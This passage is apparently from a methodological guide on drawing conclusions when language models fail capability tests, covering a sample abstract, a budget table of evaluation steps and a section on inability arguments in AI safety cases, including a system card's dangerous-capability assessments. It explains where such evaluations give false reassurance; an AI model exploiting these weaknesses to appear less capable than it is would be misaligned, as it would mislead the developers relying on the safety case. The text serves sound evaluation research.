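> In March 2026 we fine-tuned Model M (8 billion parameters, version 1.2) on 1,200 invented facts, using thirty question-and-answer templates. We then asked 300 new questions that each combined two of the facts. Answering immediately, the model got between 4 and 8 right in each of five runs, where guessing would get 6. The 95% upper limit on its accuracy was below 5% in every run, and it gave the correct answers no more probability than shuffled ones. The model recalled 98% of the single facts. The same procedure detected success when one of the two facts was natural, with 25% accuracy. Changing the order of the training data made no difference. We did not try varied documents, other objectives or other models. We conclude that this recipe does not teach Model M to combine two new facts without written steps. We draw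 no conclusion about other recipes, facts from pretraining or later models.

The title and abstract need to state the same limits as the rest of the paper, since many readers see nothing else. "Model M does not combine facts taught with question templates" is accurate, but "Language models cannot reason over new knowledge" extends a result from one training recipe to language models in general.

### If the budget is too small

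A fair objection is that nobody can afford all of this. Three kinds of data, two orders, two arrangements of documents, two objectives, three question formats, five seeds and three model sizes make 1,080 combinations. But a team doesn't need every combination, and some of the most valuable steps need no further training. In rough order of value for money, they are:

| Step | Extra cost | What can go wrong without it |
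|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the untried variations | None | Readers take a narrow result for a general one |
| Test the single facts, in recall and in use | A few hundred questions | The model never learned what it needs |
| Compare the loss with shuffled answers | Very little, if the service or model provides the loss | Partial success goes unnoticed |
| Run a control with one natural fact | A few short training runs | A faulty procedure looks like a missing ability |
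| Try the recipe most likely to succeed | New data and several runs | A bad recipe looks like a limit of the model |
| Add random seeds | One run for each seed | One unlucky run decides the result |
| Test other model sizes | Often the largest cost | The failure may be peculiar to one size |
| Change the objective or restrict which layers learn | New code and a lot of tuning | The cause remains unclear |

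A team should try a more favourable recipe before running extra seeds of the original, because repeating a bad recipe also repeats its faults. More seeds of the original Spouses experiment would probably have changed little, whereas adding natural facts changed the conclusion, although those experiments were small, with about 20 new facts in each dataset. The team should still run several seeds of the recipe it expects to work, since two otherwise identical multiplication runs gave opposite results. Running the original recipe, the control and the most promising alternative three times each takes only nine runs.

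A team that lacks the resources for even these can still publish a run claim, which is useful to others if the team describes the setup fully.

### Safety arguments that rest on inability

Wrongly claiming that a system lacks an ability is most harmful in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. An *inability argument* is the part claiming that the system couldn't cause serious harm even if nobody restricted it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes how to make one. Testers identify ways the system might cause harm and design safer *proxy tasks* that it would have to be able to do before it could cause that harm. They show that the system fails these tasks even after fine-tuning. They must then argue that fine-tuning would have revealed the ability, that the system won't acquire it while in use, and that they searched for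 dangerous strategies at least as well as the system or its users could.

Failure on a synthetic task can add to the evidence from proxy tasks. If a harmful project would require a model to apply a newly learned procedure to unfamiliar cases, failure to do this in a simple, well-controlled experiment is some evidence that the model can't complete the project. Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of a dangerous task to show a *margin of safety*, and synthetic tasks can serve that purpose. Failure on an easy version is more reassuring than failure on a hard one because it suggests that the model is further from being dangerous.

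However, the argument then also depends on inferring that the result carries over from invented to natural material, from the tested model to the one in use, and from one component to the whole task. Someone who is 80% confident in each inference and treats them as independent should be only about 51% confident that all three hold. Clymer and colleagues also say that the assumptions behind fine-tuning as a test of ability are not well understood.

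Even a sound inability argument needs an expiry date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability but other arguments to replace it as capabilities grow. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) likewise expects inability arguments to fail eventually for sufficiently advanced systems. A new model should invalidate the old result immediately, as should a better training method or new tools that might help the same model succeed. Redwood Research recommends repeating evaluations as these change. If a new test finds a dangerous ability, developers who have kept the weights secure can respond, but those who have published the weights can't withdraw them.

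A developer can set an expiry date for a negative finding by using an easier version of the task on which the model already scores above chance. If that score rises by three points a month and is 30 points below the level that would cause concern, the finding should expire well before ten months. A score at chance can't be used this way because it doesn't show how far the model is from succeeding.

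Direct tests on realistic tasks deserve more weight because they need fewer of these inferences. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) relies heavily on such tests. It concludes that the model can't replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Much of the evidence comes from experts who worked with the model and found its original ideas and strategic judgement weak. Anthropic also concludes that the model isn't close to replacing its research staff, based mainly on their extensive use of it in their daily work.

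For the second conclusion, Anthropic no longer runs its older automated tests of AI research ability, because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. Partly for that reason, it is less confident than before in its assessment of this risk. In one newer test, the model has to find the causes of engineering problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. The company thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Only ten weeks after Anthropic published these findings, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version, which would need its own assessment.

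Realistic tests can produce spurious failures too. Anthropic says getting the most scientific help from a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. Three chemistry experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them. Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0, meaning it had offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search.
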